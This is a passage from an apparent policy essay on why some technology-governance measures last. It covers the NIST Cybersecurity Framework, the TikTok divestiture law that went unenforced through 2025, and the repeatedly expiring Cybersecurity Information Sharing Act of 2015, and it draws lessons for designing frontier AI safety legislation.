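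The 2014 act helped the framework last, but the act protects NIST's general duty rather than this document. The habits of the framework's users probably mattered more. By the time Trump first took office, companies had been building security plans around it for almost three years, and consultants and software vendors were selling services based on it. States later gave companies another reason to keep using it. A 2018 Ohio law, for example, gives businesses a defense against some data breach lawsuits if their security programs follow the framework or a similar standard. Abolishing the framework would have annoyed these users without freeing anyone from a federal duty. This history fits the theory in *Persistent Unilateral Action* that a president's action lasts if it strengthens groups that support the policy and softens its opponents.

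A comparison with Biden's AI order supports this explanation. Obama and Biden both signed their orders while Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, and Trump inherited both with a Republican Congress, so the party measures in Lowande and Poznansky's model would be the same for both. But Obama's order had produced a finished voluntary document with many users, while the compulsory part of Biden's was still a proposal that industry groups opposed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which predated Biden's order, survived the order's revocation.

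The AI framework has begun to gain legal support. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some protection to companies that follow NIST's guidance and discover a violation through their own reviews. The framework has also survived a change of president, but in his 2025 action plan Trump told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The cybersecurity framework is a less useful precedent for frontier developers than for the many businesses that use AI. Organizations of every size and industry use the framework, so one company's departure would matter little. Only a handful of developers would use a frontier standard, and if two or three dropped it, few would be left. The developers would also write much of the standard themselves, and weak requirements could last for decades without making their models safer.

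Slow revision is another difficulty. NIST took more than four years to produce its first revision and almost six more to produce the second. That was tolerable because the five functions do not depend on any particular technology. A frontier standard could use equally general terms for governing a company or protecting model weights, but its tests for dangerous capabilities would need revision every few months. Those revisions would require staff and money, which a mandate alone does not guarantee. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group, said that NIST now adds explanatory details to only some reported software flaws and blamed reduced federal staffing and funding.

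### The TikTok law and the president who did not enforce it

The campaign against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, also began with an executive order. Officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. In August 2020 Trump tried to ban the app under emergency powers, but federal judges blocked the ban, and Biden revoked the order in June 2021.

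Congress then passed a statute as part of a foreign aid package. The House approved it 360 to 58 on April 20, 2024, the Senate followed 79 to 18, and Biden signed it on April 24. ByteDance had until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies that kept the app available after that date would owe up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had said it had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was about $850 billion. Only the US attorney general could sue for the penalties.

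TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The Court accepted that Congress had good reason to keep a foreign adversary from collecting data on so many Americans. TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day. On the day he took office, Trump, who now wanted to save the app, ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law. He renewed the pause four times.

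| Order signed | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. No such agreements existed in January 2025, and Trump made no certification. Even a valid extension would have ended that April.

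In the first order, Trump said he needed time to consult his advisers, review the security risks and negotiate a solution that would save the app. Prosecutors have wide discretion over which cases to bring, so a short pause by a new administration was defensible. But a decision not to sue does not make illegal conduct legal, and a later attorney general would ordinarily have had five years to sue. Apple and Google did not return TikTok to their app stores until February 13, 2025, after the Justice Department had assured them in writing that they faced no liability.

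In those letters, which became public in July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi went much further than promising not to sue. She wrote that the companies had not broken the law and that the department was irrevocably giving up its claims against them. She argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. Critics compared this to the power English kings once claimed to excuse people from obeying statutes. The comparison is fair, because Bondi's theory would let a president set aside almost any law on national security, including one about AI. The pauses were also hard to challenge in court, because the act gave private citizens no right to enforce it and the companies that faced penalties had no reason to object.

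The last order declared a planned sale a "qualified divestiture" under the act. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the deal closed on January 22, 2026, a day before the final pause ended. That was just over a year after the statutory deadline. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45 percent of the new American company. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty* reported that ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent. Its stake is barely below the level at which the act treats a company as foreign-controlled.

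The act also requires that a sale end any operational relationship with ByteDance. But according to KVIA, ByteDance's global TikTok business still manages e-commerce, advertising and marketing on the American app, and it remains unclear whether the deal removes the security risk. Congress had let the president decide whether a sale qualified, so opponents would struggle to overturn the deal. The venture has at least promised outside audits of its data security and said it would follow the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, according to Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture*. By July 2026 government lawyers had concluded that the administration could use TikTok again, despite a separate law against ByteDance's app on federal devices. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked how the lawyers had interpreted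 the word "owned".

ByteDance gave up control of a business it had refused to sell, and it would have had little reason to do so without the statute's threat of a ban. Congress had set conditions for the date and the terms, but the president chose both. Nobody enforced the law throughout 2025, yet a study that counts repeals would classify it as intact for that whole year.

This weakness applies even more to frontier AI. The industry is small enough for a president to negotiate with each company, and its executives have shown that they can reach the president by phone. A year's delay in selling an app did limited damage, while a year without enforcement of a testing law could cover several generations of models. However, a president would face less public pressure to suspend an AI safety law. Huamani (2026) reported that TikTok had more than 200 million American users by the time of the sale.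 They would have noticed a ban immediately, whereas few people would notice that a developer had to file an audit.

Congress can reduce the risk by letting people outside the administration enforce the law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would let state attorneys general sue over its transparency and reporting rules, even if a president told the Justice Department to do nothing. But only the commerce secretary could restrict a dangerous model under that bill, so its strongest power would still depend on the administration.

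### The information-sharing act that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has had a different problem, because the administration and most of the legislators who work on it want to keep it. The act protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or one another, and it exempts that information from public records requests. People often call it CISA 2015, but it is separate from the federal cybersecurity agency with the same initials.

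Congress wrote a ten-year sunset into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. The law that reopened the government on November 12 revived the act through January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. The act lapsed again for a few days until Trump signed a spending law on February 3 that extended it to September 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). That renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Another stopgap then moved the date to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. In early December the act was still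 in force but had no longer-term renewal.

The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove speech, Roll Call reported. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the act through fiscal 2035. The House Homeland Security Committee approved its own renewal unanimously. In November 2026, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They hoped to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

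Opponents of a law usually have to get a bill through Congress to repeal it, but if the law has an expiry date, its supporters have to get a bill through to keep it. Paul could not have repealed the 2015 act alone, but as a committee chair he could block a long renewal.

The practical damage seems modest so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding it. His group's members had already decided to share, so their experience is weak evidence about companies that stayed out. Cybersecurity Dive reported during the first renewal that businesses that had stopped sharing might not resume with another deadline approaching. The harm from the first lapse was limited because information that companies had shared before September 30, 2025 remained protected (Mayer Brown,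 2025).

The deadline has not led Congress to update the act, although supporters of sunsets argue that deadlines have this effect on aging laws. The February extension left the act's substance unchanged, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. Daniel wanted a medium-term renewal of the current text to give legislators time to add AI threats, such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs. Deadlines have worked better elsewhere. When Congress renewed the foreign surveillance power known as Section 702 in 2024, it added limits on FBI searches.

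Sunsets are attractive for frontier AI because a threshold or definition could be out of date within a year or two. Both the June draft of the Great American AI Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill included one. But companies lobbied to renew the 2015 act, which protects them, whereas an AI safety law would impose costs on developers. Some developers might be happy to see it expire, and they would need only one well-placed senator to block its renewal.

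Under the June draft's sunset clause, the federal duties and the ban on state rules would have ended together, so a developer that wanted to avoid state regulation would have had a reason to support renewal. If only the duties expired, that developer would be free of both federal and state requirements. Congress could avoid this by making the duties permanent and putting an expiry date only on the technical thresholds, with the old figures staying in force until an agency replaced them.
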